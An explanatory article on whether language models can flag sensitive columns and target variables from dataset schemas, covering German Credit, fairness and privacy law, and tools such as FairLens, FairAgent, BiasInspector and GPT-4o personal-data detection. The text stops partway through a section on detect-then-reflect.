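# Can a language model tell which columns of a dataset are sensitive? Judging fairness concerns from feature names

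## Sensitive attributes, target variables and what a column name reveals

Lenders, employers, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, early release or a treatment. Developers train such a model on a table of past cases, with one row per person and one column per recorded fact. The model may treat groups unequally, for example by sex or race, and researchers in algorithmic fairness have devised many measures to check whether it does. Computing most of these measures requires knowing which columns describe the groups to compare and which column holds the outcome.

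A person usually chooses the sensitive attributes and the target variable by hand, often from a list in some law. In their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Caton and Haas (2020) found relatively few works on how to determine which other variables deserve protection. Some newer tools leave this choice to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. The model receives the column names, perhaps with short descriptions, and returns the ones that look like fairness concerns.

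### The German Credit table

A widely used dataset on bank loans illustrates the task. The original, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lists 20 attributes for each of 1,000 people and labels each person a good or bad credit risk. A shorter version, OpenML's *German-Credit-Risk* (2022), keeps nine columns besides a row number: age, sex, job, housing, saving accounts, checking account, credit amount, duration and purpose.

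Each of these columns is a feature, one recorded property of each person or case. The schema is the list of column names and any descriptions, without the data values. The target variable is the column that a model learns to predict. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, uses X for the features, Y for the target and A for membership of a group such as a sex or a race. In this notation, a trained model is a function f that produces a guess Ŷ = f(X).

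The nine-column version has no target column. Anyone asked to name the target from this schema alone must either notice that it is missing or pick a wrong column, and "credit amount" is a plausible wrong choice. Hugging Face's *German Credit Data* has the same nine columns plus a tenth, "Risk", with good coded as 1 and bad as 0. That name is much less specific than the definition in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit*, a corrected edition of the data, where the outcome is whether the borrower complied with the credit contract.

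The short schema also reflects the choices of the person who shortened it. According to the note on OpenML, that person wrote a conversion script and left out several columns as unimportant or obscure. One of them recorded whether the borrower was a foreign worker. Another column had combined sex with marital status, and the short version kept only sex. A reviewer who sees only the nine names cannot tell that this information was removed, and so cannot raise a concern about it.

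### Sensitivity depends on the decision

A sensitive attribute is a feature that describes membership in a group, where treating people unequally because of that membership would be a fairness concern in the decision at hand. Whether a feature is sensitive therefore depends on the decision. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise links the harm that such attributes can cause to the context of the application. Protected characteristics are the narrower set of sensitive attributes that a particular anti-discrimination law lists, and they vary from law to law.

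The relevant law for lending in the United States is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition* bars creditors from discriminating against an applicant because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, provided the applicant has the capacity to contract. It also bars discrimination because the applicant's income comes from public assistance, or because the applicant has in good faith exercised rights under consumer credit law.

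Two of the nine columns, age and sex, are on the list, but the law treats them differently. A creditor may use age in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system does not count an elderly applicant's age against that applicant. The statute has no such allowance for sex. A flag therefore means that a column needs attention, but does not determine whether the lender may use it.

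The other seven names match nothing on the list, but the "job" column includes information about residency. OpenML gives its codes: 0 for unskilled and non-resident, 1 for unskilled and resident, 2 for skilled, and 3 for highly skilled. A lender that marks down applicants with code 0 marks down non-residents, and residency is probably connected with national origin. That would make job a proxy, a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute without naming it. Caton and Haas list zip code among the example proxies for race, and occupation among those for gender. A reader who sees only the word "job" may think of the connection with gender but cannot know about the residency code.

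The legal importance of proxies in American lending changed in 2026. Until then, Regulation B, which implements the Act, included an "effects test": a policy that disproportionately harmed one group without a legitimate business justification could be unlawful even if the decision used no listed characteristic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced on October 29 that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development corporations had sued over the change. The legal case for flagging job or housing depends at least partly on the outcome of that lawsuit, but the flags on age and sex do not, because the statute itself lists those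 characteristics.

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate each patient's chance of heart failure from a table that includes age and sex. Physicians often have good reason to consider both, but American health law also treats them as grounds for discrimination claims. AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces a federal rule that forbids health providers within its scope to discriminate through decision support tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools that use these variables as inputs and to mitigate the risk of discrimination, but it does not ban the variables. The Connecticut General Assembly's *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* describes the provision as "not intended to hinder the use of such tools".

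Age and sex thus deserve a flag in both settings, though a lender would normally keep sex out of the model, while a hospital may keep it in and monitor the results. The German Credit columns are therefore a weak test of whether a language model has considered what decision the data will inform, because the answer "age and sex" is correct for lending and defensible for diagnosis. A column for marital status, which the credit statute names but the health rule does not, would separate the two cases better, as would one for disability, which only the health rule names.

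### Fairness and privacy use the same word

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. If a bank can link the rows of its loan table to its customers, all nine columns are personal data, including the loan's duration. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, treats a few kinds of personal data as sensitive and prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

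| Characteristic | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US lending) | Patient care tools rule (US health) | GDPR Article 9 (EU privacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Named | Named | Named, as racial or ethnic origin |
| National origin | Named | Named | Not named as such |
| Religion | Named | Not named | Named, with philosophical beliefs |
| Sex | Named | Named | Not named; sex life and sexual orientation are |
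| Age | Named | Named | Not named |
| Marital status | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Income from public assistance | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Disability or health | Not named | Disability named | Data concerning health named |
| Political opinions, trade union membership | Not named | Not named | Named |
| Genetic data, biometric data used for identification | Not named | Not named | Named |

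None of the nine German Credit columns clearly falls into an Article 9 category. Someone applying that article could reasonably say that none of the columns is sensitive, while a fair-lending officer would name age and sex.

The terms "sensitive" and "protected" do not reliably distinguish the two questions. *Special Category Data*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, introduces the Article 9 categories as types of "sensitive personal data". *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness* (2023) uses "sensitive" for attributes that reveal private information and "protected" for those that can serve as a basis for discrimination. Caton and Haas use the two words interchangeably. A language model has presumably learned from text that uses the words in all these ways, so a prompt that asks only for "sensitive columns" leaves the meaning open.

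### Removing the columns, and keeping them for the auditor

Once someone has identified the sensitive columns, an obvious next step is to delete them. Under *fairness through unawareness*, as *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines it, an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use any protected attributes A in the decision. Any function that maps the remaining features X to a prediction satisfies this definition, whatever it predicts. The standard objection, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) raises, is that proxies among the remaining features can reintroduce the deleted information. The rule also depends on someone recognising every sensitive column. If nobody recognises a column as sensitive, it stays in the model and the developer believes the rule has been satisfied.

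Removing a column from a model's inputs is different from deleting it from the records. Suppose a lender removes sex from its model's inputs and then approves 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. The gap of 20 percentage points exists either way, but nobody can calculate it unless the records include sex.

*Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2019) examined how American companies handle this problem and found the rules inconsistent. Mortgage lenders had to collect the sex, race and ethnicity of their borrowers. Other consumer lenders largely could not, except to test their own decisions, because regulators had feared that collecting the data would make discrimination easier. In 2013, federal agencies found that the auto lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. Without records of race, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to use surnames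 and addresses to estimate which borrowers belonged to minorities, and some white borrowers received compensation cheques by mistake.

Under employment law, large employers collect data on race and sex and report it to regulators. They may use the data to evaluate the outcomes of their hiring procedures, but not to select candidates. A tool that identifies sensitive columns can support the same separation if the flagged columns are kept out of training but saved for the audit. If the tool drops those columns entirely, the auditor can't check the result.

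### Matching the spelling of a name

Software could look for sensitive columns before language models were used for this. FairLens, an open-source Python library from the company Synthesized, compares column names with a list of words. *Sensitive Attribute Detection*, the library's user guide, explains that the default list is in English and follows the UK government's list of protected groups. For each category, such as gender or religion, the list contains synonyms for the column name and, for some categories, typical column values.

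The source code of FairLens goes through up to three steps for each name. It converts the name to lower case and looks for an exact match among the synonyms. Failing that, it looks for a synonym at the beginning or end of the name, next to a separator such as a space or a hyphen. (As written, this step strings all five separators together into one sequence, so a name like "sex-code" does not satisfy it.) Last comes a measure of string distance, the Ratcliff-Obershelp algorithm, which can be written as

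distance = 1 − 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two strings. The code accepts a match if the distance is below 0.1. The misspelling "gendr" shares five characters with "gender", and the two have eleven characters between them, so the distance is 1 − 10/11, or about 0.09, and the column counts as gender.

In the guide's main example, the library receives seven column names: native, location, house, subscription, salary, religion and score. It labels "native" and "location" as nationality, "religion" as religion, and "house" as family status. The last label looks odd, but it must come from an entry in the library's list. With a limit of 0.1, "house" can match only itself or a six-letter word that contains its letters in order, so one of these must be listed under family status. A person decided that houses have to do with families, and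 the program applies that decision to every table, whatever the table is used for. The German Credit column is "housing", which lies at a distance of 0.33 from "house", so the entry that matches "house" would not match it.

FairLens also has an optional "deep search", which samples up to 20 distinct values from each column and compares them with the listed values. In the guide's first demonstration, the columns have names like "A" and "B", which yield nothing on their own, but values such as "male" and "hearing impairment" lead to gender and disability. A second demonstration, on criminal-justice records, is less convincing. The guide renames several columns and concludes that the library found them by content alone, but the command shown runs on the original table with its original names. Deep search also skips numeric columns, so it doesn't check the "job" column in German Credit, which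 contains a residency code it might otherwise have detected.

### Judging a name by its associations

A language model does not need a word list because it can draw on associations from its training text, which contains many statements about loans, sex, age and past discrimination. This should help when a column name does not match any listed word. In the South German Credit data, for example, the column for foreign workers was originally named "gastarb", short for the German word for guest worker. An English word list would miss it, and FairLens requires a new configuration for each language. A model trained on enough German text could connect the abbreviation with migrant labour, and then with national origin.

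Research on feature selection, a related problem, offers some evidence that language models can infer this much from names alone. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) asked language models which features would best predict an outcome. In one version, the model was given one feature name and the name of the target, such as "blood pressure" and "heart failure", and returned an importance score between 0 and 1. In another, it ranked the whole list of features. The researchers then trained ordinary prediction models on the top-scoring features and compared the results with those from standard statistical methods that select features from the data. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama-2, all now several generations old. GPT-4, the strongest, chose features about as well as the data-driven methods without seeing any rows of the data.

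The experiment measured predictive value, not fairness. The two can conflict over the same column, since age may be both a useful predictor of default and a sensitive attribute. Jeong and colleagues also found their own result counterintuitive, because datasets with identical column names can contain arbitrarily different data. Researchers can check a model's judgment of predictive value against the rows. The rows can also show what a column really contains, but they can't settle whether it is sensitive, which is partly a legal and social question. *Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (2024), a survey, warns that a model selecting features by meaning may carry over undesirable biases from its training text, and suggests keeping a person involved or combining the method with statistical ones.

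The model's judgment also depends on the information it receives. With only the column name "job", it has to guess what the column contains. OpenML's description of the codes includes the words "unskilled and non-resident", which the model can take into account without seeing any data values.

### Scoring an answer

Researchers score a model by comparing the columns it flags with a reference list drawn up beforehand. Suppose the reference list for German Credit is age and sex, and the model flags age, sex and housing. Precision, the share of flagged columns that are truly sensitive, is 2/3, or about 67%. Recall, the share of truly sensitive columns that the model flagged, is 2/2, or 100%. If the model had flagged only sex, precision would have been 100% and recall 50%.

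Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a model that flags nothing classifies seven of the nine columns correctly, for 78% accuracy, but has zero recall. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A needless flag on housing takes up a reviewer's time, or removes a useful predictor if the tool deletes flagged columns automatically. The reviewer may never see a missed column, which is a reason to prioritize recall when a person checks the list afterwards.

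Both figures depend on which attributes the reference counts as sensitive. *German credit risk dataset* (Dua and Graff, 2024), a catalogue entry for the nine-attribute data, names sex as the only sensitive attribute. The same three flags have a precision of 33% against that reference. Researchers also use different lists for different datasets. *A statistical approach to detect sensitive features in a group fairness setting* (2023) treats sex, education and marriage as sensitive in a table of Taiwanese credit-card customers. For the Adult income data on American workers, it follows the usual assumption that age, race and gender are sensitive, although that table also has columns for education and marital status. A model that flags education would be scored as correct on the first table and wrong on the second.

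## FairAgent: a system that proposes the sensitive columns and the target

FairAgent is a web application that trains prediction models to meet a fairness requirement. It is an agent, meaning that a language model plans the work and carries it out in several steps, using tools such as code. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present it in *FairAgent* as a way for people without technical expertise to build fairer models.

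FairAgent recommends the target variable and the protected feature, and the user can change them. Other tools leave these choices to the user. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes one such tool, FAIRMIND, in which a language model writes up the results but the user must first name both.

### From upload to recommendation

The user uploads a table and chooses the language model that will run the analysis. FairAgent then summarizes the table's size, the distribution of each feature, the missing values and the correlations between columns. It also describes what each feature seems to mean. The user sees this summary, and the language model receives it as context for the next step.

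The model's input therefore includes more than the schema. For the German Credit table, it could show that "job" takes four values, but not what they stand for.

The order of the steps is slightly odd, because the summary includes patterns of missing values across demographic subgroups, so the demographic columns must already be identified by then. Dai and colleagues do not explain how this is done.

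In the next step, "contextual analysis", the language model recommends a target and a set of sensitive attributes. It bases these on the meanings of the features, the relationships between them, and its background knowledge of common fairness concerns and historical discrimination. The paper's examples of sensitive attributes are gender, race, age and disability status. The paper does not tie them to any particular law, so the model has to infer whether a table concerns lending, diagnosis or something else.

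The user can accept the recommendations or replace them, and all later steps use the result.

### How the choice affects the trained model

FairAgent next prepares the data. It may fill in a missing value with the average for that person's demographic group, so the choice of sensitive column can change the data. It then trains ordinary models such as logistic regression, keeps the best one as a baseline and measures how unfair it is.

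One of the two measures is demographic parity, which compares how often each group receives a favourable prediction. For two groups coded 0 and 1,

gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)|.

The lender in the earlier example approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other, so the gap is 0.20. The other measure, equalized odds, compares the groups' rates separately for people whose true outcome was positive and those whose true outcome was negative. It therefore depends directly on the target column Y as well as the sensitive column A.

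To reduce the gap, the user picks a method or accepts the suggested one. Reweighing, for example, gives each combination of group and outcome a weight in training:

weight(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

Suppose half of all borrowers are women and half repaid, but only 20% are women who repaid. If sex and repayment were unrelated, that share would be 25%, so these women get a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. If the model has picked the wrong column as A or Y, the weights correct an imbalance that wasn't a concern.

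Finally, FairAgent searches for settings that bring the gap close to the user's limit while keeping accuracy as high as possible. The user then sees the fairer model next to the baseline.

### Results on Adult and Law School

Dai and colleagues tested FairAgent on two datasets. Adult has 14 features for each of 48,842 people, and the target is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Law School follows about 27,000 American law students from 1991 to 1997, and the target is whether they passed the bar exam. The researchers set the limit at 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.01.

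They ran the system with five language models, all of which newer ones have since replaced, and with two training methods. In adversarial training, a second model tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and the first model learns to make that harder. Constrained learning builds the fairness limit into the training itself. These are the results for adversarial training with a limit on demographic parity:

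| Language model | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | Law School: accuracy | Law School: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 83.9% | 0.047 | 72.5% | 0.050 |
| o1 | 83.6% | 0.046 | 90.2% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 0.050 | 89.9% | 0.048 |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.2% | 0.043 | 89.9% | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 83.8% | 0.045 | 90.7% | 0.054 |

All 40 results across both training methods and both fairness measures have gaps between 0.04 and 0.06. The choice of language model usually made little difference to accuracy. For example, with constrained learning and demographic parity, accuracy on Adult was between 84.2% and 84.4% for all five models. The exception is Gemini's 72.5% on Law School, which the paper does not explain.

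The tables leave out the baseline models, so they do not show how much FairAgent improved on them. As a rough comparison, an untreated model in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) reached 84.9% accuracy on Adult with a gap of 0.181 between the sexes. If FairAgent's runs also concerned sex, it removed nearly three quarters of a gap of that size and lost 0.5 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

### The missing measurement

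It is unclear whether the runs concerned sex, because the paper never says which column it treated as sensitive on either dataset. It also doesn't say whether the language model proposed that column or the researchers entered it. The paper gives no figure for how often the proposed sensitive attributes or target were right.

Good scores for the trained model don't show that the language model proposed the right column, because the training works just as well on the wrong one. If race were the main concern in the Law School data and the language model proposed only sex, FairAgent would reduce the gap between men and women to about 0.05. The result would look like any other row in the table, even though the gap between racial groups could be any size.

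GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 have identical figures for Law School in the table above, to four decimal places, which suggests that both runs ended with the same settings. Both models may have proposed the same column, or the researchers may have fixed it beforehand, so the close agreement between the models doesn't show which happened either.

Testing the recommendations would be fairly simple. Researchers could run the contextual analysis, without human correction, on a collection of tables with agreed reference lists, then report precision and recall for the sensitive attributes and the share of targets identified correctly. (A correctly identified target may still be a poor proxy for what the decision-maker cares about, which this test would not measure.) Two tables would not be enough, because a tool that finds the right target in only 22% of tables would still get both right about one time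 in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

### Whether the models already know the tables

Even a perfect answer on the Adult dataset would be weak evidence of judgement, because so much has been written about the dataset. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) describes it as widely used for studying bias related to sex and race. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* presents results under headings such as "Adult-Sex" and "Compas-Sex", which name both the dataset and the sensitive attribute. A language model trained on such papers could reproduce the expected answer without inferring it from the meaning of the columns.

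There is good evidence that models have memorized parts of Adult. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tables. Both models could give Adult's column names and possible values. Given the file's first rows, they could continue it word for word, but they could not do so from a random place in the file. Bordt and colleagues point out that the first rows of popular datasets often appear in notebooks, where programmers publish code with its output. Four of five open models also reproduced Adult's first rows; the small OLMo 7B did not.

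A model hardly needs to know a dataset's rows to name its sensitive columns, but recognising the schema and recalling what people usually say about it would help. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports something close to this. Given the start of Adult's list of column names, Qwen2.5-32b did not continue the list exactly, but it named the dataset and described its use in predicting income from census data. The printed log also contains the file name "adult.csv", and if the prompt included it, the model did not have to recognise the table from its columns alone.

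Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used more sensitive tests. They hid about a fifth of the columns in a real row and asked the model to choose the true values from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also asked models to pick the real row out of five. By their criterion, all six models in their published register had prior knowledge of Adult, although the word-for-word tests had found nothing.

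The criterion is lenient because a model only has to do significantly better than blind guessing. Anyone familiar with American society could guess that a person listed as a husband is male without having seen the table. Silvestri and colleagues accept that beating blind guessing is the weakest grade of evidence, and look for stronger evidence by comparing models with programs that use the frequency of each value.

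Neither group tested Law School. Searching the training text would be a more direct check, but the developers of FairAgent's five models have not published theirs. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, were able to search the training data of Tabula-8B, a model trained on about 4 million public tables, and found some of the test tables on which the model scored best. They also warn that the same records circulate under slightly different column names, so a search for exact copies can miss them.

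In their study, Tabula-8B reached 94.9% accuracy on one table of stroke patients, exactly what a program would get by always giving the most common answer. FairAgent's tables don't include this comparison, so it is hard to say how good 90% accuracy on the Law School bar results is.

None of this means that language models can only repeat what they have read about a dataset. Bordt and colleagues also used ACS Income, a table designed to resemble Adult but taken from a 2022 survey. Neither GPT model showed any sign of having memorised it. The researchers asked the models to predict income after seeing 20 examples, and varied how they presented the data:

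| Presentation | GPT-4 on Adult | GPT-4 on ACS Income |
|---|---|---|
| Original names and values | 81% | 78% |
| Reworded, with the same meaning | 79% | 77% |
| Names replaced by X1, X2 and so on, values standardised | 63% | 57% |

GPT-4 did almost as well on the unfamiliar table, and its accuracy fell sharply on both tables once the names and values no longer had their ordinary meaning. It was apparently using general knowledge about work, age and education that carries over to new data. This is encouraging for FairAgent, but the experiment tested income prediction. A similar comparison could test the recommendation step. If a model found the sensitive columns in Adult but missed the corresponding ones in ACS Income, it would probably be relying on what it had read about Adult.

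### BiasInspector: grading columns chosen in advance

*BIASINSPECTOR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that was tested on a larger scale than FairAgent. It measures bias in a dataset but does not train a model to reduce it. The user asks a question in ordinary language. One agent plans the analysis and runs it with a set of 46 tools, and a second agent reviews its work.

The researchers wrote 100 tasks for five datasets: Adult, the COMPAS criminal-justice records, German Credit, the MIMIC-IV hospital records and a table of student performance. The highest accuracy they report is 78%, with GPT-4o.

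That figure is not the share of tasks the agent got right. The agent grades the bias on a five-level scale, from most balanced to most biased. If x is its grade and y the reference answer, the score for a task is

1 − |x − y| / 4,

and the reported accuracy is the average over all tasks. The exact result, 77.5%, means that the agent was wrong by 0.9 of a level on average. An agent that missed by exactly one level on every single task would score 75%.

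A program produces the reference answers. For each task, it runs five metrics suited to the type of data, converts each result into a level and takes the highest. Li and colleagues checked the conversion on artificial data with known degrees of bias, and they justify taking the highest level because it reflects the most sensitive detection. This choice also means one strict metric can determine the answer. A method in their library divides the size of a column's largest category by that of its smallest, and rates anything above 100 as extreme. A column with 600 people in one category and 5 in another has a ratio of 120. If the benchmark applies the same threshold, the reference answer is the top level, even when the other four metrics indicate only a moderate imbalance.

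The metrics also don't indicate whether a column is sensitive, since they can be computed for a loan's duration as well as for the borrower's age.

Li and colleagues had already selected 100 features or combinations of features related to demographics, and they used a language model to phrase a question about each. The paper's five sample questions are about age, work class, education, marital status and occupation, and each question names its feature. The agent has to match those words to a column, which is much easier than deciding which columns to ask about.

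Another 24 tasks are deliberately vague. The paper does not print them, but it describes them as leaving the type of bias unclear, such as whether the user is asking how one feature is distributed or how two features are related. Even its example of a very general question, "Does insurance type influence the allocation of medical resources?", names the feature. On the vague tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored 69% with the full BiasInspector system and 72% with hardly any tools. Li and colleagues also graded how the agents worked, including their planning, communication and tool use, but none of those grades covers the choice of a sensitive attribute.

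### Recommending attributes without a table

Two later systems do ask a language model which groups to worry about, but they start from research articles or a description of the software rather than a list of columns.

*Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing models that detect colorectal cancer in people under 50. One agent reads research articles and summarises which patients fare worse. A second agent uses the summary to recommend fairness measures and sensitive attributes. The researchers tried three open models and ran each setup 100 times.

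They converted each answer and an expert's statement into lists of numbers, then scored the answer by how closely the two lists point in the same direction, with 1 as a perfect match. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, averaged 0.733 on the recommendations when it worked as an agent with access to reference material, and 0.713 when asked directly without that support.

Such a score is hard to translate into columns found or missed. The expert mentions Black and Hispanic patients, patients of lower socioeconomic status and men, and recommends three fairness measures. An answer that left out socioeconomic status but named the right measures might still score well. Ionescu and colleagues call the score a proxy for quality and report no precision or recall for the recommended attributes.

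Their method may still have an advantage over relying on general associations. Men with this cancer have poorer survival than women, and an agent that reads about the disease can find this out. A model that relies only on familiar cases of sex discrimination might look for harm to women instead.

The other system, Bita, helps software testers find fairness problems. The tester describes a product, and ChatGPT or Gemini lists possible concerns using passages from fairness research. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) tried it on a sign language translator and a lipstick application. It listed regional dialects, the diversity of signers and differing physical abilities for the translator, and skin tone, facial asymmetry and limited motor control for the lipstick application. A list taken from an anti-discrimination law would not contain all of these. The researchers did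 not compare the answers with a list drawn up beforehand, so we can't tell from the two examples what Bita missed.

### Overriding a suggestion

Dai and colleagues argue that using fairness methods requires expertise that many practitioners lack. A developer who has never thought about fairness might not name any sensitive columns, and FairAgent at least provides a list to start from. The user can also correct the list with knowledge the language model doesn't have, such as what the codes in the "job" column mean.

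A missed column is harder to correct than a needless flag because the user has to think of it unprompted, which the tool's intended users are less likely to do. The paper says that FairAgent reduces development time and the need for expertise, but it reports no test with users, so we don't know how often people change the suggestions or whether their changes are improvements.

Direct evidence on this kind of deference is scarce. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) state in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* that people tend to overtrust machine-generated outputs, but they cite another article for this. Their own experiments tested agents that write whole machine-learning pipelines, not the people who use them. The worry seems reasonable, but the extent of the deference in this setting is unknown.

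Some evidence suggests that a default measure could replace the ones people would otherwise choose. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people without a specialist role in AI chose measures for assessing a model's fairness. They most often picked counterfactual fairness (31 selections), which asks whether a person's prediction would change if that person belonged to another group. Their own definitions followed with 28 selections, then equal opportunity, a relative of equalized odds, with 20. AI experts appear to use several of the popular measures less often. If a tool had preselected demographic parity, some participants might have left it in place, though the study did not test this.

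Researchers could run a small experiment with columns, giving one group of users a correct list of sensitive attributes, a second group a list with one attribute missing, and a third group no list. If the second group overlooked the missing attribute more often than the third, the incomplete list would have made those users less careful.

FAIRMIND avoids the problem by making users name the protected feature, but that doesn't help much if they don't know what to name. A tool could instead ask for the user's own list before showing the model's. It could also show a verdict and a reason for every column, including the ones it did not flag, so that the user of a lending model would see "job: not sensitive" and could disagree.

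## Tests on personal data: how well models judge columns from names and context

Precision and recall figures are missing for FairAgent, but they exist for the related task of detecting personal data. Organisations need to find the personal data in a dataset before they publish or share it, and GDPR fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover give European ones a strong incentive to do so. Privacy researchers have therefore labelled thousands of columns and measured how many a language model identifies correctly. The task looks much like flagging sensitive attributes, because the model receives a column and some context, then classifies the column.

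However, some personal data, such as an email address, is rarely a fairness concern. In a bank's own copy of the German Credit table, a perfect detector of personal data would flag all nine columns. Scored against a reference list of age and sex, it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 2/9, or 22%. The privacy tests are therefore good evidence of whether a model can work out what a column contains, but weaker evidence of whether it can pick out the few columns that matter for fairness when every row describes a person.

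### GPT-4o against Presidio and CASSED

In *Detection of Personal Data in Structured Datasets Using a Large Language Model*, Agisha Ntwali, Rück and Heckmann (2025) asked GPT-4o whether each column of a table contains information relating to a natural person. The prompt gave the dataset's title and description, the column's name and ten most frequent values, and the names of all the other columns. It also included one solved example, a column of first names. GPT-4o judged one column at a time and answered true or false.

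The researchers compared it with two existing tools. Presidio, an open-source program from Microsoft, uses patterns, rules, checksums and a component that recognises names of people and places. Unlike FairLens, it mainly searches for recognisable items such as phone numbers. Its main module is designed for running text, so they fed it each table by column or by row and kept whichever set-up worked best on each dataset.

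CASSED uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to read a column's name and some of its values as if they formed a sentence. The model can take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves no room for the neighbouring columns. CASSED's developers trained it on DeSSI, a large and mostly synthetic collection of columns that they released for this purpose. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues retrained the public version to give a yes-or-no answer.

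They used four test sets: the part of DeSSI reserved for testing, 13 tables from the data-sharing site Kaggle, 20 from OpenML, and MIMIC-Demo-Ext, a set of hospital tables covering 100 intensive-care patients. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The researchers calculated F1 once for personal columns and once for non-personal ones, then averaged the two.

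| Test set | Columns | Of these, personal | Presidio | CASSED | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSSI | 6,272 | 3,413 | 0.793 | 0.996 | 0.766 |
| Kaggle | 246 | 155 | 0.293 | 0.349 | 0.902 |
| OpenML | 258 | 82 | 0.684 | 0.501 | 0.964 |
| MIMIC-Demo-Ext | 163 | 43 | 0.662 | 0.724 | 0.829 |

CASSED performs almost perfectly on DeSSI but poorly on Kaggle and OpenML. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues suspect it learned patterns specific to DeSSI. CASSED's developers do not say whether they kept columns from the same table together when they split the data, so the test columns may have been closely related to columns in the training set.

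GPT-4o did worst on DeSSI, where many column names are random or misleading by design. It classified a column of email addresses named "kzwwskxzgjgc" as non-personal, although the prompt presumably included addresses from the column. It also missed "oib.1", a column of Croatian national identification numbers, though CASSED recognised it. On OpenML, GPT-4o missed "userid" and "customer_id.13". The researchers consider the rate of missed personal columns still too high for practical use.

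### What the reference labels reward

One of the three authors labelled the Kaggle, OpenML and MIMIC columns, and the paper doesn't mention anyone else checking the labels. The labels follow the GDPR's broad definition of personal data. GPT-4o was likewise instructed to include information that "relates to a person, even if it is not directly identifiable". The reference labels for the Titanic passenger data mark "Cabin" and "Ticket" as personal, and GPT-4o classified them the same way.

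The other tools were not given this definition, and their categories conflict with it. The researchers counted anything Presidio labels a location as non-personal. When they retrained CASSED, they did the same with the DeSSI category "GPE", which usually means countries, cities and similar places. Yet the reference labels for the OpenML tables count "Customer City" as personal. CASSED missed this column, which the researchers find surprising, but it had probably learned from its training labels to classify cities as non-personal.

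The Kaggle results suggest a broader mismatch in definitions. GPT-4o classified 91% of those columns correctly, CASSED 39% and Presidio 30%. A program that called every column personal would have scored 63%, and reversing all of Presidio's answers would have given 70%. Tools that do so much worse than guessing are probably applying a different definition, at least in part, so some of GPT-4o's lead comes from having been asked the question being tested.

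The choice of tables also made the task easier. The OpenML set includes data on iris flowers, fish, forest fires, wine quality and avocado prices. A model can label every column in such a table non-personal once it identifies that the rows don't describe people. In the absenteeism records of a Brazilian courier company, by contrast, nearly every column relates to an employee. Much of the task is therefore deciding whether a table is about people, which is already settled when a fairness review begins.

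The Kaggle set also contains Adult, which GPT-4 had partly memorised in tests by Bordt and colleagues. Agisha Ntwali and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen these popular tables in training, but note that it could not have copied the answers directly because their labels were new. GPT-4o's lead over CASSED is smaller on the MIMIC tables, the only ones they describe as definitely real. On MIMIC, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, while always answering "non-personal" would be right 74% of the time.

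For fairness, the most useful MIMIC example is "marital_status", which GPT-4o flagged and CASSED did not. The researchers do not report how often GPT-4o found columns like this. DeSSI has separate categories for gender, race, religion, nationality and sexuality, but the researchers merged them with bank account numbers, passports and other personal data before scoring.

### Detect, then reflect

A detector that treats every address as sensitive will flag a company's head office along with a patient's home. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) tried to avoid this with a procedure they call detect-then-reflect, which separates what a column contains from whether it is sensitive in that particular table. They released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

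The language model detects a column's type from the column's name and five of its values. It chooses one of 27 types, such as email address, gender, ethnic group or generic identifier, or answers "None". If it answers "None", the procedure records the column as non-sensitive and stops.

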